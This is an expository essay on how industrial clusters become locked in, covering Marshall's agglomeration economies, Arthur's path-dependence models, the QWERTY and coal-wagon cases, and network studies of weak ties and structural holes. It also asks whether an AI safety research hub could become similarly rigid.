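# Regional and cognitive lock-in: how successful industrial clusters became rigid, and whether an AI safety hub could

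## What a cluster is and what it means for one to be locked in

A cluster is a geographic concentration of firms or organisations in the same or linked lines of work. Most people today would give Silicon Valley in electronics as the example, but the Ruhr in coal and steel and Detroit in cars were once just as obvious. Some clusters have outlived several changes of product and technology. Others led their industry for decades and then responded slowly, or hardly at all, when conditions worsened. Economic geographers call this lock-in, which means that a region or group keeps to its established course although a better one exists, because changing course is difficult or not considered.

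Some people ask whether the same thing could happen to AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work happens in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to several of the companies that build the systems. Researchers who share employers, funders and friends may come to share blind spots too. The evidence on industrial regions is older and much more extensive, so it comes first.

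### Why similar firms gather in one place

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall distinguished why an industry settles in a place from why it stays. An industry may settle somewhere because of geology or by accident. Marshall attributed Sheffield's cutlery trade mainly to the excellent grit of its grindstones, and he repeated a tradition that Lancashire owed its mechanical skill to Norman smiths who came to Warrington in the time of William the Conqueror. An industry stays because firms gain from one another's presence. Economists now use the term agglomeration economies for the benefits an organisation gets from being near others, such as shared labour, suppliers and knowledge.

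The first benefit of a cluster is its labour market. The owner of an isolated factory may find plenty of general workers but not the one specialist he needs, and a specialist who loses his job there has no other employer nearby. In a town full of similar firms, the owner can look for specialists locally and the specialist can look for another job. Marshall also saw a social benefit, since an employer and employee who fall out do not have to keep working together.

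Firms in a cluster also gain from specialised suppliers. Marshall described Russian villages that lived off woodwork, one of which made only wheel spokes and another only vehicle bodies. The advantage grows when machinery is used, because a supplier who does one small step for many neighbours can keep an expensive machine in constant use and so pay for it, which none of those neighbours could do alone.

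Knowledge also spreads informally in such a district, where it is, in Marshall's phrase, "in the air". If one cutler finds a better way to temper a blade, the neighbours hear of it, discuss its merits, and add ideas of their own. Their children learn much of the trade without being deliberately taught.

Later economists added to this list without overturning it. *What Distinguishes 'Good' from 'Bad' Industrial Agglomerations?* (Hassink, 1997) reviews their work and points out an apparent paradox, that firms in a cluster both co-operate and compete more than firms scattered across a country. They lobby together and train workers together, but they also know one another, read about one another in the local press, and want to outdo one another.

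### How the advantages become obstacles

Hassink complained that the fashionable theories of the 1980s and early 1990s could not explain why some clusters fell behind despite the advantages of proximity. The theories were based on successful regions, such as the small-firm districts of northern and central Italy, but the features they used to explain that success (dense links between firms, supportive local institutions, a common purpose) were often present in declining regions too. Baden-Württemberg in south-western Germany, which several of these theorists had held up as a model, was itself in serious economic difficulty by the mid-1990s.

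In 1990 the economic geographer Gernot Grabher named the problem the "rigid specialization" trap. As Hassink reports the argument, the old industrial districts drew their early strength from a local industrial atmosphere, highly specialised infrastructure, close ties between firms and strong political support, and these strengths later became serious obstacles to innovation. Marshall's advantages might become obstacles in the same way. A workforce with one superb skill has less to offer an employer who needs a different one. A supplier whose machine fits one customer's product cannot easily sell to anyone else. Talk between cutlery shops may spread every improvement in cutlery but very little other news. Hassink borrows the German scholar Läpple's image of the local milieu as both an amplifier and a filter, which can strengthen a good development but also keep out the information and newcomers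 needed for renewal.

Still, Hassink warned against expecting a fixed relation between the form of a region's networks and how the region fares, because the conditions under which a given kind of network succeeds keep changing. The trap is therefore only a possibility, and anyone who claims that a particular region fell into it has to show evidence.

### What has to be shown before decline counts as lock-in

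Geographers borrowed the idea of lock-in from economics. In *Path dependence and regional economic evolution*, Martin and Sunley (2006) complained that their colleagues had done so without properly examining the debate over it. That debate matters here because a region can decline, or keep doing the same thing for a century, for reasons unrelated to lock-in.

Marshall warned that a district dependent chiefly on one industry is liable to extreme depression if demand for its product falls or the supply of its raw material fails. Because of this exposure, the district would be poorer for a time even if everyone in it saw the trouble coming and responded sensibly. The usual remedy is to have several industries, so that one can keep local shopkeepers in business while another recovers.

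Rivals may also do the work more cheaply or better. Sheffield's cutlers lost their lead to Solingen in Germany, and Solingen later faced a challenge from the Japanese town of Seki. Hassink lists these cases separately from those in which ties within the cluster had dulled competition. If a rival has lower wages or better access to materials, new ideas at home may not close the gap, however many there are. So we can't tell just from one town overtaking another whether the losing town could have kept up.

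In practice the causes are hard to separate. Hassink's own article gives two explanations for the troubles of Massachusetts. The first, from the business economist Michael Enright, is the decline of the minicomputer and lower defence spending. The second is from AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied the electronics firms along Route 128 near Boston and blamed large, self-contained companies that shared little with their neighbours. Both may be right, since an inability to change often begins to hurt when demand falls.

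The remaining confusion is with success that merely persists. Economists speak of path dependence where the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), pointed out that this need do no harm at all, and they sorted the cases into three degrees:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but costs nothing. If the rival video formats VHS and Beta were equally good, the triumph of VHS was an accident that left nobody worse off.
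- In second-degree path dependence, people later discover that another choice would have been better, but they could not have known it at the time. They may regret the outcome, though they made no avoidable mistake.
- In third-degree path dependence, a better course was both known and feasible, and people did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard the first two degrees as common and only the third as a remediable error. They argue that writers on the subject often make the third seem plausible by pointing to the weaker two. A cluster that has made the same goods in the same valley for generations, and still makes them well, is a first-degree case. Some geographers also use the word lock-in for this successful phase. Valdaliso, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Lock-in, resilience and path development in old industrial regions*, distinguish positive lock-in, in which growth reinforces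 itself, from negative lock-in, in which the old structures have become a source of rigidity. The definition given at the outset covers only the negative phase.

A claim of lock-in therefore has three parts: a better option existed, it was within reach, and something local kept people from taking it.

An alternative counts as better only if it is still better after paying for the switch. Suppose a steelworks can run its old furnaces for 80 euros a tonne, and a new works, with the cost of building it spread over its output, would produce at 90. The firm is right to keep the old furnaces, although nobody starting afresh would build them. Liebowitz and Margolis state the general rule that an old technology remains more profitable as long as its average variable cost is below the average total cost of the new one. If the new works would produce at 70, keeping the old furnaces wastes money, and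 the firm's failure to switch needs explaining. If nobody could have known that until ten years later, the case is only second-degree path dependence.

It is usually harder to establish whether the better option was within reach, because a region seldom has a single owner who can decide for it. Each firm may prefer to stay as it is as long as the others do, even though all would gain by moving together. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if coordinating the move would cost more than it yielded, no feasible alternative existed. That is a fair demand, but if every obstacle counts as a cost, lock-in becomes impossible by definition. Even a powerful group's refusal to change would then count as a cost, when it is what a study of a region's lock-in needs to explain.

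The best evidence that a region could have taken a different course is often a similar region that took it. Valdaliso and colleagues chose two old industrial regions of northern Spain, Asturias and the Basque Country, because they had similar starting points in the early 1970s and went through the same national crises. By 2022 output per head was 73 per cent of the European Union average in Asturias and 102 per cent in the Basque Country. The comparison makes it plausible that Asturias could have taken another path, but does not prove it, because the Basque government's fiscal autonomy gave it more public money per inhabitant.

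Asturias also shows why it is hard to call an obstacle "local". The national government paid regular subsidies to keep the region's coal mines working, so at least part of what tied Asturias to coal came from Madrid. When an obstacle has both local defenders and outside funding, researchers need to assess how much each contributed.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), writing in a dictionary of law and economics, found no empirical support in private markets for the claim that past decisions had locked in inferior outcomes. They added that less is known outside markets. This matters for regions, because councils, ministries and unions help decide what gets built and what gets closed.

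### Functional, cognitive and political lock-in

Grabher's study of the Ruhr gave geographers their usual division of the local obstacles into three kinds.

- **Functional lock-in** is rigidity from stable relations between firms, above all suppliers that depend on a few large customers.
- **Cognitive lock-in** is rigidity from a shared view of the world that leads people to misread signs of change, for instance by taking a lasting fall in demand for a passing slump.
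- **Political lock-in** is rigidity from a coalition of firms, unions and public bodies that protects the existing industry.

Each kind has a recognisable mechanism. A supplier that has sold to the same buyers for thirty years through personal contacts may never have needed a marketing department, and so has none when those buyers stop buying. A large employer may refuse to release land to an incoming firm for fear of losing its skilled workers, while the town council, which depends on the employer's taxes, sees no reason to object. Cognitive lock-in is the hardest to demonstrate, because a mistaken forecast looks much the same whether it came from groupthink or bad luck. It tends to occur alongside political lock-in, and Valdaliso and colleagues describe the two as strongly related.

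Hassink (2005), in *How to unlock regional economies from path dependency?*, identified political lock-in as the particular hindrance in old industrial areas, and described it as a thick tissue of institutions that slows restructuring "unnecessarily". That qualification matters because slowing a closure so that miners can retrain may be good policy. Only the test above can distinguish this from slowing a closure that would leave everyone better off.

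Not every specialised region becomes locked in. *Rethinking Regional Path Dependence* (2009), a working paper in economic geography, argues that the standard model built around lock-in applies only narrowly and that it stresses continuity at the expense of change.

### Adaptation and adaptability

Capable people may let a region become rigid partly because rigidity is a by-product of doing well. In *Organizing Diversity*, Grabher and Stark (1997) distinguished adaptation, which is fitness for present conditions, from adaptability, which is the capacity to respond to conditions not yet known. Writing about Eastern Europe after socialism, they feared that rapid and complete privatisation would suit firms to current markets while eliminating the variety of organisations from which later solutions might come.

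They illustrate the trade-off with a computer model of the Nova Scotia fishing fleets, which Allen and McGlade built in 1987. In the model, skippers called "Cartesians" fish only where they know there are fish, while "Stochasts" take risks and search for new schools. A fleet made up only of Stochasts catches little, because nobody uses what the others have found. A fleet of Cartesians settles on the most promising spot and quickly fishes it out. Mixed fleets, which resemble the real ones, do better than either. The simulation shows that an efficient search can be self-defeating, but this result depends on fishing depleting the stock, whereas markets more often change for reasons that a region did not cause.

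Grabher argues that a region stays adaptable through redundancy: skills, land, money and people not yet committed to any one use. This can look like waste, and some of it is. Boschma (2014), in *Towards an evolutionary perspective on regional resilience*, observed that writers on regions had said a great deal about how adaptation harms adaptability and very little about how adaptability harms adaptation. A region that is always searching for something new may lose the focus and cohesion that made proximity worthwhile. Grabher and Stark similarly concede that variety without any selection turns into noise.

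### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No one method covers the whole test. For example, a history can document what people refused to do, but it can't test what would have happened if they had decided differently.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | How sensible individual choices can add up to an inferior result, and on what assumptions | Whether any actual region meets the assumptions |
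| Network studies | How news and opportunities travel through closed and open groups | Whether a closed group missed anything worth having |
| Regional histories, of decline and of renewal | What people knew, proposed and blocked, and when | What would have followed from another decision |
| Studies of firms | How an old skill or belief hinders new work inside an organisation | Whether a whole region behaves like a firm |
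| Comparisons of regions | That a similar place took another course | Which of the many differences between the places mattered |
| Statistics on many regions | Which mixes of industry tend to go with growth or new industries | Why one particular region did as it did |
| Measurements of AI safety research | How far people, money and topics are concentrated | Whether the concentration narrows anyone's ideas |

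## Formal models of path dependence and what they prove

Marshall saw that when competing firms' costs fall as they grow, one firm will eventually take the whole market, but he could not say which, except that a good start would help. Economists call the underlying condition increasing returns: the more people have chosen something, the more the next person gains by choosing it. Several final outcomes are then possible, and knowing everyone's tastes and costs is not enough to predict which one will occur. In *Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modelled the choices one at a time and let chance decide the order in which people make them. The journal version, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), gave the idea of lock-in its standard form.

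### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Suppose that two new technologies, A and B, can each replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, each when their old machine wears out. They need a machine, so they cannot wait to see how things develop. Each person buys whichever technology gives them the higher return at the time and keeps it, without benefiting from later improvements. Nobody owns or promotes either technology.

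The adopters are of two types, in equal numbers. R-types have a natural preference for A and S-types for B, perhaps because they work under different conditions. Both types also gain from earlier adoptions, since a technology that many people have used has usually lost some of its faults. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are these:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
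|---|---|---|
| R-type adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The a's and b's are the returns each technology would give its first adopter, and r and s are how much each earlier adoption adds to those returns. R-types initially prefer A, so a_R is greater than b_R, while S-types initially prefer B, so b_S is greater than a_S.

An S-type abandons B when A pays him more:

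a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

Collecting the adoption numbers on one side and dividing by s gives the condition that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the algebra, also derives:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the S-type's original preference for B, measured in adoptions. Let b_S be 10, a_S be 8 and s be 0.1. The critical lead is then 2/0.1, or 20. If 50 people have chosen A and 30 have chosen B, an S-type would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B, so he is indifferent. With one more adoption of A, he chooses A. The total number of adoptions makes no difference. Puffert uses the same figures in *Path Dependence* and finds that, with 80 adoptions of A, an S-type chooses A if B has fewer than 60. Similarly, R-types abandon A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

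### Why a random order of arrival ends in lock-in

If the R-types have equally strong tastes, B also needs a lead of more than 20 to win them over. We also assume that anyone who is indifferent follows his own taste. As long as neither technology is more than 20 ahead, each R-type who arrives adds one to A's lead and each S-type takes one away. If the next arrival is equally likely to be either type, the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once A's lead reaches 21, both types choose A, so every arrival widens the gap and the lead can never shrink. Mathematicians call such a boundary an absorbing barrier.

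In an endless queue, the lead will reach one barrier or the other with probability one. From any point between them, 41 R-types in a row would be enough to lock in A. The odds against such a run in any given batch of 41 arrivals are about two trillion to one, but they are the same for every new batch, so the probability that it never happens is zero. Ordinary fluctuations produce lock-in much sooner, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions by the standard gambler's ruin result. Arthur notes that the exceptions are freak sequences, such as R and S alternating indefinitely.

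He also notes that lock-in is no longer certain when the number of adopters is finite. With these figures and only a hundred adopters, about 7% of queues would end in lock-in. This matters for regions because many regional industries have fewer than a hundred firms.

An observer who knows every payoff can calculate each technology's odds of winning but can't predict which one will win. Suppose R-types were twice as attached to A, so that B needed a lead of more than 40 to win them, while A still needed a lead of only more than 20 to win the S-types. A's chance of taking the market would be 41 in 62, or about two in three. The outcome depends on the order in which old machines happen to wear out. Arthur calls these "historical small events", meaning anything the observer doesn't know, whether or not it is truly random.

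These results depend on increasing returns. If earlier adoptions made no difference, the lead would still vary at random, but after 10,000 adoptions it would typically be about 100, and the market would be split almost evenly. If adoptions made a technology more expensive, as happens with hydroelectric power once the good dam sites are taken, people would turn to whichever technology was behind. The order in which early adopters arrived would have no lasting effect in either case. Applying the model to a real industry therefore requires showing that returns increase there.

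The model also explains why lock-in is hard to reverse by paying people to switch. When A is 21 ahead, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 will bring an S-type back to B, but when A is 200 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 18. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the losing side achieve nothing, while very large ones may swing the market and drive out the former winner.

### Where an industry settles

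*Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (Arthur, 1989) models industrial location with regions in place of technologies. Firms with different needs enter in random order, and each chooses a region partly for its merits and partly for the firms already there. If the gains from having neighbours rise without limit, one region gets the whole industry with probability one. Geographical attractiveness and the order of entry together determine which region that is.

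If the gains have a ceiling, several regions may share the industry. Using the earlier figures, suppose each firm adds 0.1 to its region's appeal, but only up to the fiftieth firm. A firm that prefers region B by 2 points will go to A only if A has more than 20 extra firms that count. Once B has 30 firms, A can never have that large a lead, because only its first 50 count. So if both regions reach 30 before either gets more than 20 ahead, they share the industry for good. If one gets more than 20 ahead before then, every later entrant goes there. Arthur found that when regions share the industry, firms distribute themselves exactly as they would if other firms' locations didn't matter to them.

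A ceiling on the benefits of clustering seems the more natural assumption for most real clusters. A town's hundredth toolmaker presumably helps its neighbours less than the third did, and crowding raises rents.

Even without a ceiling, the location model explains why an industry gathers in one region, not why the firms there keep doing the same thing. A region could attract every electronics firm in a country, and those firms could still change their products every decade. In a model of the rigidity of the Ruhr or Detroit, A and B would have to be trades open to firms already in the region, such as steel and some alternative, with suppliers and technical colleges raising the payoff to whichever trade was bigger. The algebra allows this, but the model would then need evidence of what kept local firms in a trade, beyond evidence of where the industry is located.

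Even a region's hold on its industry may be weaker than the model implies. *How Industries Migrate When Agglomeration Economies Are Important* (1996), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis report, models firms that gain from a cluster because it supports a wide variety of local suppliers. Some firms buy much less from those suppliers than others do, so they lose little by leaving. They can move to a better site on their own, and the region may lose an advantage it first gained by accident.

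*History and the Sizes of Cities* (2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, cites evidence that cities keep their size after their original advantages become obsolete. It attributes this to past events that determined which of several possible long-run outcomes occurred, rather than to old buildings and equipment that have yet to wear out. If so, path dependence operates at the scale of whole cities, though a city that keeps its size is not necessarily locked in.

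### Whether the winner can be the worse choice

The example with two types of adopter also does not show that everyone could be better off. If A wins, the R-types have what they wanted and the S-types do not. To show a general loss, Arthur used a different table of payoffs, in which all adopters are alike. A gives its first adopter 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B gives 4 and gains 0.3. Both give 13 after 30 adoptions, and B is better beyond that. But the first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, the second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and so B is never adopted. The person who arrives after 90 others receives 19 from A, but would have received 31 from B if the others had all chosen B.

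Liebowitz and Margolis observe that the order of arrival does not affect the outcome in this second example, since everybody would choose A in any order. So Arthur's first example shows an accident that harms only some people, while his second shows a general loss that no accident caused. A model can combine the two, but it needs both sets of assumptions to produce the popular story, in which a trivial accident leaves everyone worse off.

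Liebowitz and Margolis then asked what the adopters are assumed to know. In one case, they know the whole table, and each adopter's payoff depends on how many people finally choose the same option, as with a technical standard. If they expect more than 30 adopters, they can all see that B will be better, and it is rational for each to choose B if the others do. In another case, the payoff depends on one's place in the queue. Everyone would then like to go last, and the process starts only if nobody is allowed to wait. If nobody knows that B will improve, the choice of A is only second-degree path dependence. Third-degree path dependence requires that someone knows B would be better and still fails to profit from correcting the choice of A.

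For regions, they argue, the landowner is best placed to put it right. A landowner in the region that will eventually be better can let the first firms in cheaply and recover the money from the high rents that later firms will pay. If the table's figures are applied to locations, and all ten firms in each group receive the same payoff, a hundred firms would earn a total of 1,450 at A and 1,750 at B. B's landowner can therefore afford to outbid A's.

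This argument is good where one owner holds much of the land and wants only the rent. Where ownership is scattered, each owner would rather a neighbour paid the subsidy. Liebowitz and Margolis recognise this problem but reply that owners at the better site have more to gain, so that site can still win even if they are worse at solving it. The argument is also weaker for the large employers who hold back land to keep their workers, because they are not seeking the highest rent.

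Puffert defends the models on other grounds. People who adopt a new technique seldom know how it will develop, and the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the approach applies where expectations rest on limited information. Arthur and his fellow pioneer Paul David also used "lock-in" for any stable outcome, including one that nobody could have prevented, so showing that an error was unavoidable does not refute lock-in in their sense. Whether the error was avoidable does matter under the stricter definition this report uses for regions.

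### Keyboards and coal wagons

The best-known alleged case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in 1873 so that his machine's type bars would jam less often. The machine soon went out of use, but the layout remained. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), David explained this by the way people learned to type. As Puffert recounts it, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines they could find typists for, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. August Dvorak introduced an alternative in the 1930s that seemed much faster in early trials, but few people ever adopted it.

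David named three conditions that produce this kind of persistence. The parts of a system have to fit one another, as a typist's training has to match the keyboard. Costs fall as more people use the same system. Investments, including the effort of learning, are hard to reverse. Under these conditions, changing one part at a time is pointless, so the whole system has to change at once, which is expensive.

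Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990, showing that the trials favouring Dvorak's keyboard were unreliable and citing ergonomic studies that estimated its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. On the evidence they preferred, retraining a typist would never pay for itself. They also argued that typewriter makers had competed hard and could have offered training with their own keyboards, so a much better design would have had a chance to succeed.

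The reply refutes the claim that the world would gain by switching, but it is less effective against David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that rival makers provided training in the years when touch typing spread, while David had shown that independent schools taught QWERTY. He also cites an estimate by the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. So history probably did matter, though the loss in efficiency is modest and nobody has shown that it was worth avoiding.

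British railways, which carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, are a stronger candidate. According to research by Scott that Puffert reports, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned a return to society of about 24 per cent. The railways knew this, but collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. A railway also saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The change came only after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines.

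This case looks more like the trouble of an old industrial region than the keyboard does. Better equipment was known and the gains were large, but a division of property and legal rights that had once made sense stood in the way. Even so, Puffert hesitates to call it third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law and the ownership sooner. Researchers studying a region's failure to change will often lack a similar estimate.

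### Why geographers wanted models that change

In Arthur's models, the same two technologies are available throughout and tastes stay fixed. Once one technology's lead has crossed a barrier, only an outside shock can undo the result. Economic geographers found this a poor description of places where firms open, close and change their products all the time.

Martin and Sunley (2006) argued that regions stay on their paths not only because of increasing returns but also because of sunk investments, local institutions and customs, and ties with other regions. As Valdaliso and colleagues summarise their position, negative lock-in is a possible but not inevitable outcome of path dependence, and some places are more prone to it than others. A theory of regions therefore has to explain why lock-in varies from place to place, whereas in Arthur's simplest model it is certain.

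It also has to leave room for people who try to change the course. In Arthur's model, adopters respond to payoffs, but nobody founds a college, lobbies a ministry or persuades a rival to move with them. *Towards a comprehensive understanding of new regional industrial path development* (Hassink, Isaksen and Trippl, 2019) quotes a later complaint by Ron Martin that the standard models contain "little about agency", meaning how people create and alter the paths they are on.

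Martin's 2010 article *Rethinking Regional Path Dependence* describes three ways a path can change gradually, without a shock. In layering, new elements accumulate beside the old ones, as when firms with slightly different products join an industry and gradually change its character. In conversion, people turn existing firms, skills or institutions to a new purpose. For example, a college founded for cutlers might begin to train makers of surgical instruments. In recombination, people combine existing resources in a new way. The early British car industry seems to be an example, since Hassink and colleagues cite research showing that it depended on skills from coach building and cycle making. Old industries can therefore provide resources for new paths as well as obstruct them.

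Suppose we change the adoption model so that half of what people learn from using A also helps those who use B, and vice versa. Each adoption of A then adds 0.1 to A's payoff and 0.05 to B's, so A's advantage grows by only 0.05. The lead at which S-types abandon B rises from 20 adoptions to 40. If everything people learned carried over, S-types would never abandon B, however large A's lead. This reasoning suggests that whether a dominant industry shuts out alternatives depends on how useful its skills are elsewhere, which researchers can at least try to measure.

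Researchers can't directly measure how well a neglected alternative would have done. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have proved preferable to petrol cars if they had received the same development. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that a similar claim about electric cars can't be refuted, because it depends on knowledge that people would have gained only by investing differently. Both points are sound. Under increasing returns the rejected option remains undeveloped, so its present performance, which is all we can observe, is a poor guide to what it might have become.

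Liebowitz and Margolis called the theoretical case for such errors "only a demonstration of possibility", and that is about right for regions. A valley may have made steel for a hundred years because increasing returns shut out something better or because steel was the best business available there, and the models cannot show which.

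## Network studies: closed groups, weak ties and structural holes

Everyone in Arthur's models knows the current return on each option. Real manufacturers learn about most alternatives from other people, so their contacts affect which ones they consider. Sociologists disagree about which contacts are most useful. Some favour network closure, in which a person's contacts also know each other, while others favour contacts who have never met and who belong to different social groups.

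### What closed groups do well

Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, made the best-known case for closure. His main example was the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where a merchant would let another examine a bag of stones in private, with no formal insurance against the other man swapping a good stone for a poor one. The merchants belonged to a close Jewish community, lived in the same part of Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and often married into each other's families. A thief would have lost his family, friends and congregation as well as his business. Without these ties, the merchants would have needed expensive insurance or could not have traded this way.

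Suppose a supplier cheats two customers. If they know each other, they can tell each other and both stop buying from him, but if they have never met, each has to punish him alone. Coleman concludes that this kind of closure, in which a person's contacts know each other, makes people trustworthy, since nobody can acquire a reputation among people who never talk to each other.

Closure may not be enough by itself. Writing about New York's diamond merchants, the legal scholar Richman gives much of the credit to private arbitration that spreads information about their past dealings. He adds that the trade admits only people who can inherit a good reputation from their families. An honest outsider with a better way of selling diamonds would presumably struggle to get started.

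Closed groups also make it easier to pass on tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down. A cutler learning his neighbour's way of tempering a blade may have to watch it many times and ask more questions than a stranger would put up with. Burt (2004) argues mostly for open networks in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, but he accepts that complex knowledge moves relatively easily between people in a dense network.

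Coleman himself acknowledged that effective norms can discourage new behaviour that would benefit everyone, as well as behaviour that does harm. The neighbours who keep a merchant honest can also make it awkward for him to try a different business.

### Why news often comes from acquaintances

The case for openness begins with Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He measured the strength of a tie by the time, emotion, confidences and favours that two people share. If Anna spends a lot of time with both Ben and Clara, Ben and Clara will probably meet, and they will probably get on because people tend to resemble their close friends. So Anna will seldom have two close friends who don't know each other. For the sake of argument, Granovetter assumed that this never happens.

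He then asked which ties can be bridges, a bridge being the only path between two people. Suppose Anna and Ben are close friends. If Anna has another close friend, Clara, then Clara knows Ben, so news can get from Anna to Ben through Clara and the tie between Anna and Ben is not a bridge. It could be one only if neither of them had any other close friend, which is unlikely in a network of any size. So bridges are almost always weak ties, meaning connections between acquaintances. But many weak ties are not bridges. An acquaintance who spends his time with Anna's close friends will rarely tell her anything that they don't.

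Granovetter tested the idea on a random sample of professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found their job through a contact, 16.7% were seeing that contact at least twice a week at the time. Another 55.6% saw the contact more than once a year but less than twice a week, and 27.8% once a year or less. Some found their jobs through old college friends or former colleagues they had almost forgotten.

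These figures are less persuasive than they look. Donald Light pointed out to Granovetter that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if it travelled at random. If each person had 10 close friends and 90 acquaintances, the roughly 17% of jobs that came through close friends would be 1.7% per friend, and the roughly 83% that came through acquaintances would be 0.9% per acquaintance. A close friend would then be almost twice as useful as an acquaintance. Granovetter replied that close friends are more eager to help, and that if news travelled in proportion to the time people spend together, far more of it would come from close friends. Nobody had the data to settle the question.

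Watts remarks in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* that the famous article is almost entirely qualitative, which may surprise readers. Its other evidence is suggestive at best. In one experiment, white Americans tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger by passing it along a chain of people who knew each other. Half the chains eventually reached the target when the first white person to hand the booklet to a Black person described that person as an acquaintance, compared with 26% when they said "friend".

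Granovetter also explained that bridges form between workplaces in a profession when specialists change employers and keep some acquaintances at their old firms. Marshall's district, with its many similar employers, should produce many such ties, but most of them will connect people within the district. A steel engineer may have acquaintances in every mill in the valley and still know nobody in another industry.

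### The LinkedIn experiment

*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on Granovetter's question. LinkedIn suggests new contacts to its members through a feature called "People You May Know". In experiments in 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of the feature's algorithm. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, and others more strong ones. Members in the second experiment alone made about two billion new connections.

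The random assignment matters because ambitious or sociable people may have both more acquaintances and more job offers, and people looking for work may make new contacts. Because members saw different versions at random, the researchers could isolate the new ties that the versions created and estimate how many jobs followed from them. They counted a job as coming through a tie if a member joined a company where the contact had been working at least a year earlier, and if the two had connected at least a year before the move.

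Simple correlations favoured strong ties, as they had in earlier studies of Facebook, but the experimental estimates did not. When the researchers measured strength by the number of contacts two people shared, moderately weak new ties were the most likely to lead to a job. The likelihood rose up to about ten shared contacts and fell after that. When they measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most likely to lead to a job and the strongest were the least likely. The probability that any one tie would lead to a job was well under 1% in every case.

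Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties did in industries that use a lot of software and information technology, while strong ties led to more in industries that use less software and fewer robots. The comparison uses applications because too little time had passed since the 2019 experiment to see who got the jobs.

The experiment answers Light's objection for jobs on LinkedIn, since it estimates the effect of adding one more tie of each kind. It does not show that the contact passed on any news, because the researchers saw only that both people had worked for the same company. Members were also free to ignore the suggestions. A job vacancy is easy news to pass on, because anyone can describe one in a sentence and the listener usually knows whether he wants it. The news that would help a declining region, for example that its best customers are about to change materials, may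 be much harder to explain and to believe.

### Structural holes and the measure of constraint

Burt shifted attention from the strength of a tie to the groups it connects. A structural hole is a gap between two groups that have few connections to each other, and a broker is someone with contacts in both. Burt argues that people within a group tend to think and behave alike, so a broker knows of more options than people who stay inside one group. A broker can pass a good practice from one group to the other, or combine ideas from both.

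To measure how far a person lacks such opportunities, Burt uses what he calls constraint. For person i, it is

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's networking time and energy that goes to contact j. For each of i's other contacts, q, the inner sum adds the share that i spends on q multiplied by the share that q spends on j. A contact who also takes up much of the other contacts' time therefore counts for more. Squaring the total gives extra weight to contacts on whom i depends heavily.

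The table is a worked example for a person who gives equal attention to four contacts. In it, the contacts also divide their time equally and know nobody outside the group.

| The four contacts | Value in the brackets for each contact | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None know each other | 0.25 | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 |
| They form two pairs who know each other | 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 4 × 0.375² ≈ 0.56 |
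| All know each other | 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375 | 4 × 0.4375² ≈ 0.77 |

More contacts reduce constraint only if they bring separate connections. Eight equal contacts who are strangers to each other give a constraint score of 0.125. In very small and dense networks the raw score can exceed 1, so Burt divides by the maximum possible score and multiplies by 100.

In 2001 Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. The company had many structural holes. Among its 89 most senior supply-chain managers, 62% of the connections were within a business unit and 35% were with headquarters, while only 3% joined one unit directly to another. Burt asked every manager whom they talked to about their work, and what one change would most improve the supply chain. He received 455 ideas, which two senior executives rated on a five-point scale without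 knowing whose they were.

Managers with low constraint (45 or less) had ideas rated 2.4 on average, and both executives dismissed 14% of them. Managers with high constraint (72 or more) averaged 1.5, and both executives dismissed 43% of their ideas. Senior managers generally had better ideas than junior ones, but this difference disappeared once Burt allowed for constraint. The following year, managers with the most open networks were more than twice as likely to get a promotion or an above-average pay rise as those with the most closed networks.

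These findings do not show that introducing a manager to strangers would improve his ideas. Burt writes that the association between brokerage and success "cannot be causal", because people act, not networks. Inventive managers may look for a wider range of contacts. Colleagues may also seek them out, which would lower their constraint, because Burt's count of a manager's contacts included everyone who named that manager. When he counted only the people managers had named, the association was weaker but did not vanish. The ratings were two executives' guesses about what an idea might be worth, and nobody measured what it saved.

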